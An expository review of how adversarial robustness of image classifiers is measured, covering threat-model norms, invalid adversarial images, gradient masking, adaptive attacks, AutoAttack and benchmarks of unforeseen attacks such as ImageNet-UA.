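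The mismatch probably grows as models improve. A model that relies on the same features as people can be fooled only by changing those features, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that images computed on robust networks fool people more easily. Experiments by Yang and Zhou in 2026 also suggest this, though they used a separate classifier in place of people. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, attacks on adversarially trained encoders left more recognisable traces of the target in the picture than attacks on ordinary CLIP did. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, there was almost no trace for any encoder. Average scores were between 0.08 and 0.39, compared with about 5.4 for an even blend with a real picture of the target. Invalid images are therefore a bigger concern for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than for ImageNet at 4/255.

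### Replacing the norm

Tramèr and colleagues proved that replacing a norm with a distance that perfectly matches people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every picture would be closer to all pictures of the same kind than to any picture of another kind. One could then classify any picture by keeping a single labelled example of each kind and choosing the nearest. An imperfect distance could still be more useful than a norm.

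Formulas designed to match human vision have had mixed success. A common one, SSIM, compares the local structure of two pictures and scores their similarity, with a maximum of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated copy scored only 0.36. Two portraits of different people, made by swapping one actor's face for another's, scored 0.95, while one of those portraits and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.87.

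In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed a learned distance, which compares a trained network's internal activations on the two pictures instead of their pixels. By this measure, a blurred or noisy copy can be close to its original even when the pixels differ a lot. However, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that all such distances are vulnerable to adversarial attack. An attack that searches for pictures at a small learned distance may fool the distance measure instead of the classifier. The search is also harder than with pixel distances, because the set of allowed pictures has an irregular shape and an attack can only approximately move a picture back into it.

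Muthukumar and colleagues propose a limit that depends on the picture. For a picture x, they collect training pictures x̃ with other labels, up to 50 per label, and treat the direction u from x to each one as unsafe. The threat of a change δ is

max over x̃ of ⟨δ, u⟩ / (½‖x̃ − x‖),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the picture in the direction u, and negative values count as zero. If a picture of another class is 20 units away, a change of length 12 straight towards it has a threat of 12/10 = 1.2. A change of the same length at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of 0. Random noise mostly points away from other pictures, so a lot of noise can carry little threat.

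One illustration uses four altered versions of a photograph of rose hips, all with an L∞ size of 240/255. The threat was 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for noise and 3.16 for a change that put a different object in the picture. Motion blur left the rose hips recognisable, but its threat of 1.30 exceeded the natural limit of 1. The exact version of the method would require knowing where people's labels change in every direction, and the training pictures are only a rough substitute for that knowledge. Shifts can still cause false alarms. In the striped example, if a plain grey picture belonged to another class, the shifted stripes would have a threat of 55.4/(½ × 27.7) = 4.

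They also rescored six ImageNet models at an L∞ budget of 16/255, allowing only changes that also met their new limit. The best model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. The lowest-ranked model's rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking the model above it, which rose from 5% to 13%. The new limit only shrinks the set of allowed changes, so no score could fall, and the test still excludes most rotations. Part of the increase may come from a weaker search, since they ran an ordinary attack and then moved its result into the smaller set.

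Researchers can ask people whether a picture looks altered instead of relying on a distance formula. In *SCOOTER*, 346 people each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 that an attack had altered, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Three of the six attacks recoloured the pictures and three used image generators. None of the six passed the study's test, which required statistical evidence that an attack's average rating was within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. Failing to find a difference was not enough to pass, because a small study can easily miss one.

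But the raters judged whether a photograph looked altered, not whether it still showed the same thing. People can recognise a lizard even when it has been badly recoloured, and a pirate who streams a boxing match doesn't care whether viewers notice the border. Raters could also judge a picture unaltered when the attack had changed the object in it. People are also too slow to judge images during the attack's search. A 20-step attack on 10,000 images produces 200,000 altered pictures, and a *SCOOTER* participant needs about 18 minutes to rate 106. Bartoldson and colleagues use people only at the end, to remove invalid images from the benchmark, but attacking a different model would produce different images, which would need new labels.

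### Text and tables

Text has no reasonable norm to start from. "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" differ by one word, while a good paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. Attack programs therefore often use a second model to score how close an altered sentence is in meaning to the original, and accept the sentence if the score is above some threshold.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which a similarity checker missed a change in meaning. The model under test classified whether a sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side." It correctly labeled "Two men are sitting down" as following. The attack changed this to "Two women are standing down", which the model correctly labeled as a contradiction. The checker still rated the two versions as similar, so a standard attack would have recorded an error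 by the model, although only the checker was wrong.

Morris measured how often checkers fail by replacing at least three words with their opposites while trying to keep the similarity score high. He compared these successes with ordinary successes against nine language classifiers, at many thresholds, and summarised the comparison in a score where 0 means the checker is useless. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a common checker, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word in context, scored lower in all nine cases, between 0.29 and 0.59. Attacks fooled the classifiers more than twice as often as they fooled the checkers, so most reported errors may be real. Still, Morris cites a study in which people judged that examples from two well-known attacks kept their meaning only about 65% of the time. If an attack reported an 80% success rate and 65% of its successes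 were valid, the true rate would be 52%.

A stricter threshold would remove some of the false successes, but it would also reject honest paraphrases, so the test would miss real errors.

Tables add another difficulty, because there may be no appearance for a person to compare. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income, from £0 to £200,000, and number of missed payments, from 0 to 10, both scaled to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of about £6,300 in income but not a single missed payment. Neither limit depends on whether the applicant still deserves the loan. Some allowed changes may also produce an impossible record, such as one whose total no longer matches its parts. Deciding which changes are harmless takes knowledge of lending, and comparing the original and altered rows by eye doesn't help much.

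### What would settle the question

A large labelling study could answer much of this question for photographs. Researchers would take a random sample of test images and, at several values of ε, have both programs and people try to change what each picture shows while staying within distance ε of the original. Independent raters who had never seen the originals would name the object, with "something else" and "cannot tell" among the options. Other raters would label the unaltered pictures to show how often people disagree even when nothing has been changed.

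The study would estimate, for each ε, the share of balls that contain a picture people label differently. If that share is close to 7% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a robust accuracy of 74% is still informative after a correction, but a score of 95% would suggest that the model keeps the same label for some pictures that people label differently. If the share is near zero for ImageNet at 4/255, researchers can safely reuse the original labels there. The same raters could label rotated, recoloured and patched pictures to show how far each kind of change can go before a picture needs a new label, but robustness to those changes would still need separate tests.

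For text, people would have to read a random sample of each attack's reported successes to see how often the meaning had changed. Researchers could then correct the attack success rate for that share, much as they correct for a judge's false positives.

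## Whether the attack finds the errors that exist

Even if researchers agree on which pictures an attacker may submit and what each one shows, an attack program can miss errors. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, far too many for a program to try every allowed combination. An image on which it finds nothing counts as robust, even if the search was simply too weak. Therefore

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images whose errors the attack missed.

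Because the last term is never negative, the measured figure is only an upper bound, and it can be far too high. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) re-examined a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. In the original evaluation, some of the model's internal averages had kept updating during the attack. They corrected this, ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20, and measured about 1%, so the original attack had missed errors on roughly 59% of the images.

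### How a model can hide its errors

PGD and similar attacks follow the slope of the loss. In gradient masking, a defence hides or distorts that slope without removing the errors, so these attacks can miss them.

Suppose a model receives a number x between 0 and 1 and returns "cat" if x is below 0.5 and "dog" otherwise. The attacker starts from a cat at x = 0.42 and may move x by up to 0.1, so the allowed set runs from 0.32 to 0.52. The model wrongly returns "dog" for every input from 0.50 to 0.52.

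1. In the undefended model, the loss rises steadily with x. The attack computes a positive slope at 0.42 and moves right in steps of 0.02. On the fourth step it reaches 0.50, and the model returns "dog".
2. The defender now rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before the model sees it. Inputs from 0.3 up to 0.5 become 0.4, and inputs from 0.5 up to 0.7 become 0.6.
3. This turns the loss into a staircase. The step around 0.42 is flat, so the slope is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. It stays at 0.42 and reports no error.

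The rounded model returns the same label as the original for every x, so it makes exactly the same errors. But its measured robust accuracy on this input rises from 0% to 100%.

An attacker can get around this in several ways. They can run the attack on the undefended model and submit the result, 0.50, to the defended one. They can also try random points, since a tenth of the allowed set consists of errors, though random search is much less effective on real pictures. A third method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), computes the slope as if the rounding step left x unchanged, but still checks the answer on the real model. The slope is then positive again, and the attack finds the error in four steps.

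Defences can also mask gradients with randomness. If a model adds fresh noise to every input, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and the gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. The attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many runs. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large number can also defeat a simple attack. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the label stays the same, but the probability of the correct label gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero.

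Training can unintentionally have a similar effect. Adversarial training with FGSM takes little compute because each attack is a single step. But a model trained this way may suddenly become vulnerable to attacks with many steps while still resisting FGSM, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Anyone who tested such a model with FGSM alone would think it robust. According to *Make Some Noise* (2022), starting FGSM from a random point at first seemed to solve the problem, but it returned at larger perturbation budgets. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found no catastrophic overfitting at standard budgets when developers adapt an existing model to a new task.

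### When a stronger attacker does worse

In the rounding example, an attacker who knows everything about the defended model fails with PGD, while an attacker who has only the undefended model succeeds. Researchers call this pattern hardness inversion. It shows that the stronger attack was run badly. An attacker with more knowledge or more freedom can do everything a weaker attacker can, so true robust accuracy can't be higher against the stronger one.

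The pattern also appears when an attack with many steps finds fewer errors than FGSM, or when a larger budget produces fewer errors than a smaller one. It is clearest when an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for such results.

Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 overrated defences by 2018, and the guidelines did not end the problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Florian Tramèr and others, which found overestimated scores for 13 defences published after the guidelines. That study also noted that two flawed evaluations, one of them from before the guidelines, had run PGD for only 7 and 10 steps.

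An adaptive attack takes account of everything the defence does, whereas a standard attack may ignore the part that matters. For example, one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues examined combined a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images. The original evaluation attacked only the classifier and reported a robust accuracy of 99%. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that pursued two goals at once, a wrong label and internal activations like those of an ordinary image. Robust accuracy fell below 12%. (Researchers have defeated language-model defences with adaptive attacks as well.)

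Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little incentive to try hard. Pintor and colleagues therefore automated some of the checking. They identified six ways in which an attack that follows slopes can fail:

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The slope is zero or the program cannot compute it | No usable slope at the starting image | BPDA |
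| The slope is random or noisy | The loss varies a lot among nearly identical images | Average over many runs |
| The program returns its last attempt, not its best | An earlier attempt succeeded | Keep the best attempt |
| The attack stops too early | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | It fools a simplified copy but not the real model | Attack the whole defence |
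| The search gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

The third failure was a programming mistake that affected PGD in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. A program can detect all six failures, but fixing the last two still takes a person who understands the defence. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find bugs but can't show that none remain.

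### Planting an error

Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct check. They compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by finding a faulty line without having to disprove the theorem. Similarly, a reader should be able to reject an evaluation without first breaking the defence. Their binarization test does this by planting an error in the model and running the paper's own attack to see whether it finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

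1. Draw random points well inside the norm ball, and one or more points on its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the model except the last, and train a new last layer with two labels. It must return one label for the original image and the inner points, and the other label for the edge points.
3. Run the original attack on the new model. An error certainly exists, because every edge point is within the budget and gets a different label from the original image.

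The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. It is also compared with a random search that makes about as many tries, because errors that a random search would also find are little evidence that the attack works well.

The attack behind the 60.15% figure found the planted error only 4% of the time before the corrections and every time after them. A second version of the test, for defences with detectors, requires the attack to find an image that the detector rejects. This exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The evaluation that had reported 99% scored 0.26 on the first version and 0.63 on the second.

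The test detected 11 of 13 published evaluations that were in fact too weak. This figure is better understood as a detection rate than as evidence that 85% of evaluations in the field are bad, since the sample consisted of defences that somebody had already broken or that Zimmermann and colleagues broke themselves.

The two misses had different causes. In one evaluation, the attack worked, but the researchers had set it to push the model away from its own answer instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this because the new two-label model is always right on the original image. In the other evaluation, the planted errors were too easy to find, and random search found them more than 75% of the time.

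A failed test also doesn't make an attack useless. Four of the improved attacks that later broke these defences failed it. The errors they found were real, so they could show that a high score was wrong, but a better attack might have lowered the score further. An attack can also pass by finding the planted errors and still miss harder ones. The test assumes a particular kind of last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect people who invent unusual defences to design their own versions of it.

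### Running several attacks

Another remedy is to run several attacks, as RobustBench does with AutoAttack. The four attacks in AutoAttack have different weaknesses, so one may find an error that another misses.

Two parts are versions of automatic PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size so that nobody can weaken it by choosing a bad one. The first version uses the ordinary loss. The second uses

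−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores of all. If a model multiplies every score by 1,000, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally and the loss stays the same, so this trick no longer hides the slope. The third part, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, so it works even where the slope is zero.

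A defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. For one 2019 defence in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB.

AutoAttack is still a fixed program, so a new defence may obstruct all four of its attacks. RobustBench reduces this risk by restricting which models it accepts, to keep out defences that merely obstruct gradients, and by accepting results from adaptive attacks. One adaptive attack lowered the second-place CIFAR-10 model's score by about two points. AutoAttack's error could be far larger for defences that RobustBench excludes.

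Two implementations of the same attack can also give different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a project that tested 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. For each network, it combines the best results of all the attacks into a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. An attack's optimality is the share of the combined attack's damage that it achieves alone.

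Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 90% and the combined attack reduces it to zero at a budget of 0.1. If no attack succeeded, the area under the curve would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the combined attack leaves an area of 0.03 and a single attack leaves 0.036, the combined attack has removed 0.06 and the single attack 0.054, so the single attack's optimality is 0.054 / 0.06 = 90%.

On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. In the example above, the model's average accuracy over the whole range of budgets would be about 35% with the first version and 74% with the second. If a paper reports only "we used APGD", readers therefore can't judge the score.

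### Combining attacks under a fixed budget

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the same measure to build better combinations. They started with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD, and a limit on queries (forward or backward passes through the model). At each step, a program added the queries that made the most progress per query towards the pool's best result. Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them.

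At the budgets AutoAttack normally uses, and with 12,000 queries per image, the results on those 13 models were:

| Norm | Models on which the new combination did at least as well as AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of all changes) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means the attack found more errors. The largest gap was in L2 on an ImageNet model trained against L∞ attacks, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. AutoAttack had therefore missed errors on about one image in 20. AutoAttack needed fewer queries, at most about 7,600 per image, but the new combination did at least as well in L2 even when limited to 4,000.

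The L∞ result is more reassuring for existing leaderboards. The two methods gave L∞ scores within half a point of each other on all 20 CIFAR-10 models in the study, including those used to choose the combinations. Each score came from 1,000 images, so it may differ by a few points from the score on the full test set, but both methods attacked the same images.

Agreement between two searches doesn't prove that they found every error, and these two could miss the same ones because both use versions of APGD. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool can't properly test defences that mask gradients, because every attack in it uses gradients. AutoAttack has an advantage here because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use them. A certificate gives firmer evidence because it proves a minimum accuracy against every allowed perturbation. For the certified "student" network that Melis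 and colleagues trained, this minimum was less than a percentage point below the accuracy AutoAttack measured, so AutoAttack missed errors on fewer than 1% of the images, if any.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. More queries can only lower a model's measured score, so if a new model already scores lower after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, developers can reject it without running the rest. This is sound for predicting the new model's score under the full attack. But it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because the established model's score is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

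### Is there a single worst attack?

Many papers treat PGD as nearly the worst an attacker can do. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) tested this by taking well-known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. The pieces were four losses, three ways of weighting the gradients, three norms, four methods of taking steps, and two optional features, one of them a random starting point. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

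The researchers ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets, including handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, malware and network traffic. No attack was best at every budget. On an undefended digit classifier, PGD ranked 49th among the 192 attacks designed for L∞. It needed a budget of 0.29 to push accuracy below 1%, compared with 0.24 for the best existing attack and 0.22 for the best new one.

Sheatsley and colleagues' ranking of the attacks also depended on how they measured success. Two known L2 attacks, DeepFool and FAB, removed most of the digit model's accuracy while barely changing the images, but never got it below 1%. Both attacks failed completely if success required accuracy below 1%, although the researchers considered them clearly superior on the full curve.

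An attack that works well on one model can do badly on another. In one comparison on digits with an L2 budget, the ten best attacks on the undefended model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. Rankings on the other datasets were also poor predictors of rankings on CIFAR-10. Ranks can exaggerate differences, since many of the L2 attacks performed almost equally well on the digits. Still, these results are a good reason not to choose an attack based on its success against a different model.

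Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that a worst-case attacker is best represented by a group of attacks. Their theoretical attacker picks the best single attack at each budget. Combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, can be stronger. For example, if two attacks fool a model on opposite halves of the images, either attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, while the combination leaves 0%.

### The shifted perturbation

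Amerehi and Healy (2025) report in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* that a slightly modified FGSM can beat AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack combines several strong searches. They computed an ordinary FGSM perturbation and transformed it slightly before adding it to the image. Models that had seemed robust to AutoAttack were vulnerable to this modified attack.

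The abstract concludes that defences may generalise poorly beyond their assumed threat models and that narrow evaluations can inflate scores. Which conclusion applies to a particular model depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. If every pixel value stays within ε of the original, the error was inside the norm ball, AutoAttack missed it, and the reported robust accuracy was too high. If some values differ from the original by more than ε, the new attack tests a different threat, and the old score may still be accurate.

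Some transformations of a perturbation can't take it outside an L∞ ball. FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly +ε or −ε. Shifting this pattern a few pixels to the right only moves the changes, so the largest is still ε. Rotating it usually means averaging neighbouring values, and the average of numbers between −ε and +ε stays in that range. But adding a constant to the pattern or scaling it up can exceed the limit. If ε is 8/255, adding 2/255 gives changes of up to 10/255.

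The abstract describes the transformation as slight but doesn't specify its type or size. "Shifted" could mean that the pattern moved sideways or that its values increased. The abstract therefore doesn't establish that AutoAttack mismeasured anything.

Shifting the FGSM pattern sideways seems unlikely to do much damage to an ordinary adversarially trained model. On a linear classifier, FGSM matches each change to the sign of its weight, and shifting the pattern breaks that match. If a shifted pattern did better on a deep network, the original gradient must have been a poor guide for the attack. AutoAttack and the 2026 combinations also agree closely, so a one-step attack is unlikely to find many new errors in these models.

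AutoAttack's failure to find errors that the shifted attack finds would be less surprising for defences based on purification, which Amerehi and Healy list among their keywords. These defences use an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it, often adding random noise. The randomness can mislead gradient-based attacks, and *DiffBreak* (2024) used adaptive attacks to break such defences. The shifted result is easy to check. For each image on which only the shifted attack succeeded, one can subtract the original from the altered picture, after any clipping of pixel values, and compare the largest difference with the ε that AutoAttack used.

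### What a better search cannot repair

A perfect search would make measured robust accuracy equal true robust accuracy, removing the false successes caused by masked gradients, faulty code and attacks that stop too early. It would probably lower the scores of adversarially trained image models only slightly under the usual L∞ limit. But it could remove almost all of the reported score for a new kind of defence that nobody has attacked adaptively, as the falls from 60% to 1% and from 99% to below 12% show.

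An attack that finds every error at one perturbation budget still doesn't show how a model performs at other budgets. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Minimum-norm attacks help because they estimate accuracy across all budgets, though somebody still has to decide which budgets matter for a given system. A better search within the allowed set also wouldn't find an error on a rotated photograph or a repainted background, since both fall outside that set.

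A stronger search can make the labelling problem worse, because the search stops at any allowed picture that changes the model's answer, including pictures that no longer show the original object. The top CIFAR-10 model got 2,629 attacked images wrong, and Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of them as invalid. These attacks cannot detect the opposite failure, in which the picture's meaning changes but the model's answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues produced such pictures for models with certificates, on which even a perfect attack would report no error.

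## Whether results under one attack predict results under another

Nobody can test a model against every attack that a real attacker might try, so a small-perturbation score is most useful if it predicts how the model will do against untested attacks. This is a matter of convergent validity, which researchers can test by running many kinds of attack on the same models.

### Three meanings of "stronger attack"

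A paper that reports a failure against a "stronger attack" may mean any of three things:

- *A better search.* The allowed set stays the same, but the attacker looks through it more thoroughly, for example with AutoAttack instead of 20 steps of PGD.
- *A larger budget.* The attacker makes the same kind of change but can make more of it, for example 8/255 instead of 4/255.
- *A different kind of change.* The attacker warps the picture, say, instead of adjusting each pixel a little.

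A better search can never raise the measured score, and a larger budget can never raise the true robust accuracy. In both cases, the evaluator can measure any drop by running the attack.

Rankings can still depend on the budget. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, describe two earlier benchmarks that compared Transformers, a newer type of network, with the older convolutional type. Transformers were more robust in one benchmark but had no advantage in the other. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the benchmarks' different budgets, so they plot accuracy over a range of budgets in their own benchmark of 55 ImageNet models.

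The inclusion argument does not apply when two attacks make different kinds of change, because neither set of changed images contains the other. A slightly warped picture usually lies outside the norm ball, and the ball is full of images with faint pixel noise that no warp could produce. A model could in principle resist every change of one kind and none of the other, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

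### Attacks made of snow and wood grain

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark for this purpose ("UA" stands for "unforeseen adversaries"). Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023), in a revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wrote 19 attacks that alter photographs in ways other than small pixel changes. Each has a drawing function A, which takes the photograph x and a list of hidden variables δ and produces the altered picture:

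x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the snow attack, the hidden variables set the brightness of each snowflake. In the wood attack, they shape a pattern of rings laid over the picture, and in the elastic attack, they set how far to drag each point. The program runs PGD on the hidden variables, so every step produces a picture with snow, rings or warping rather than arbitrary pixel noise. The budget ε limits the hidden variables, but the pixels may change a lot.

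How an attack searches for perturbations greatly affects the measured accuracy. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left average accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

Eight of the attacks make up the benchmark. Besides snow, wood and elastic warping, they are JPEG (which alters the compressed version of the picture), glitch (shifted bands of colour), pixelation, kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Gabor (patches of striped noise). The other eleven, including fog, are for developers who want to tune a defence. Developers may not train on the eight. A model's score, called UA2, is its average accuracy under them:

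UA2 = (1/8) × the sum of the accuracies under each attack.

Raters could still recognise most of the attacked pictures, choosing the right label for 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of the originals. Glitch was the main exception, at 80.2%. Most of the models' failures are therefore real errors, though no model should be expected to reach 100%.

The table compares UA2 with accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 4/255. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network and ViT is a Transformer. DINOv2 is a ViT trained without labels on a very large image collection.

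| Model | Adversarial training | L∞ accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50 | L∞ | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base | L∞ | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞ | 58.0% | 22.3% |

Kaufmann and colleagues found that adversarially trained models with higher accuracy under norm-bounded attacks tend to have higher UA2, though they show this only in a plot, without a coefficient. Models without adversarial training don't fit the pattern. ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassified every image in the L∞ test, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50.

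DINOv2's first place may depend partly on the optimizer the attacks use. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with two versions of APGD, DINOv2's L∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight unforeseen attacks also use PGD, so a stronger optimizer might lower DINOv2's UA2 as well.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training because it gave ResNet-50 a higher UA2. But that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained model scored 39.7% and the L∞-trained model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. The JPEG attack is also the one most similar to a small-perturbation attack, since it applies an L∞ limit to the numbers in the compressed file. Without it, the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large would average 21.9%, higher than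 the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base at 20.0%. So some of the agreement between L∞ accuracy and UA2 may arise because one of the eight attacks resembles the L∞ test.

### Training harder against one norm

The first version of the benchmark shows what happens when developers push the L∞ score higher. In the 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained 48 models on a 100-class part of ImageNet and tested them with eight attacks. They scored each model against an attack as

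100 × (the model's total accuracy over six attack sizes) / (the best total that adversarial training against that attack achieved).

A score of 100 therefore means roughly that the model does as well as models trained for that very attack. The unforeseen score is the average over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. These were the results for L∞ training at different budgets:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen score |
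|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The L∞ score and the score against unforeseen attacks both rose as the training budget increased to 4/255. Between 8/255 and 32/255, the L∞ score rose from 82.6 to 88.1 while the unforeseen score fell from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer choosing by L∞ score would have picked the model trained at 16/255, although the model trained at 4/255 was more accurate on clean pictures and did better against unforeseen attacks.

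Kang and colleagues think that training at large budgets fits the model to L∞ changes at the expense of everything else. Lower clean accuracy explains some of the fall in the unforeseen score but probably not all of it, since clean accuracy dropped by about a ninth between 8/255 and 32/255 and the unforeseen score by a quarter. The model trained at 32/255 still had more than twice the unforeseen score of the undefended model, so L∞ training did carry over to some extent, but the unforeseen score stopped improving at a much smaller training budget than the L∞ score did.

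Training against more norms hardly helped. The best L2-trained model scored 50.7 on unforeseen attacks. Training against both L∞ and L2 raised that to 50.9 but took twice as much compute.

### The same model under three attacks

Results on CIFAR-10 show how uneven the carry-over can be. The following figures for ResNet-50 appear in Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, who took them from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*:

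| Training attack | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

Each model did best against the attack it was trained on. The L2-trained model kept much of its accuracy under L∞ changes, but the L∞-trained model lost more than half its accuracy under L2 changes. The attack budgets may explain some of this difference, since the L2 budget of 1.0 is twice the one RobustBench uses. Training on either norm gave little protection against warping, and training on warps gave almost none against either norm.

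An attacker who can choose among several kinds of change does even better. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues counted a picture as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded (L∞, L2, JPEG, warping or recolouring). The L∞-trained model classified 0.5% of the pictures correctly, and the L2-trained model 12.3%. A model trained on changes limited by a learned perceptual distance reached 32.5%, although it had not trained on any of the five attacks.

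That last result is encouraging for anyone who wants protection from unforeseen attacks, but only part of it is robustness carrying over from one attack to another. The perceptual distance allows such a wide range of changes that it covers much of what the five attacks can do, so the model had in effect already trained on many of the images they produce.

Nie and colleagues' own defence, a form of purification, scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks. Adaptive attacks later broke defences of this type, so the high scores may partly reflect the difficulty of searching through the image generator, which affected all three attacks, rather than general robustness.

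### A bound on the loss from an unforeseen attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to one attack must extend to another. The developer trains on an allowed set S(x), and T(x) is a larger set that contains it, such as all small pixel changes plus all small warps. L_S and L_T are the model's average losses on the worst inputs in S(x) and T(x). The model consists of a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into scores for the labels.

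The bound depends on how far an attacker can move the features. Dai and colleagues call this the variation:

V(h, T) = the average, over pictures x, of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ for any x₁ and x₂ in T(x).

The reasoning then takes three steps:

1. S(x) includes the unaltered picture, so the worst loss over S(x) is at least the loss on that picture.
2. An attacker using T(x) can move the features away from those of the unaltered picture by at most V(h, T) on average. If the scores change by at most σ for each unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most ρ for each unit of change in the scores, this adds at most ρσV(h, T) to the loss.
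3. Therefore L_T ≤ L_S + ρσV(h, T).

A model will do almost as well against the new attack as against the old one if the new attack can change its features only slightly. But a developer who has not foreseen the new attack cannot compute V(h, T), which measures how much the features can change.

Dai and colleagues therefore add an assumption. They suppose that there is an *expansion function* s which limits the unknown variation in terms of the known one, so that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor the developer might end up with. The bound becomes

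L_T ≤ L_S + ρσ · s(V(h, S)).

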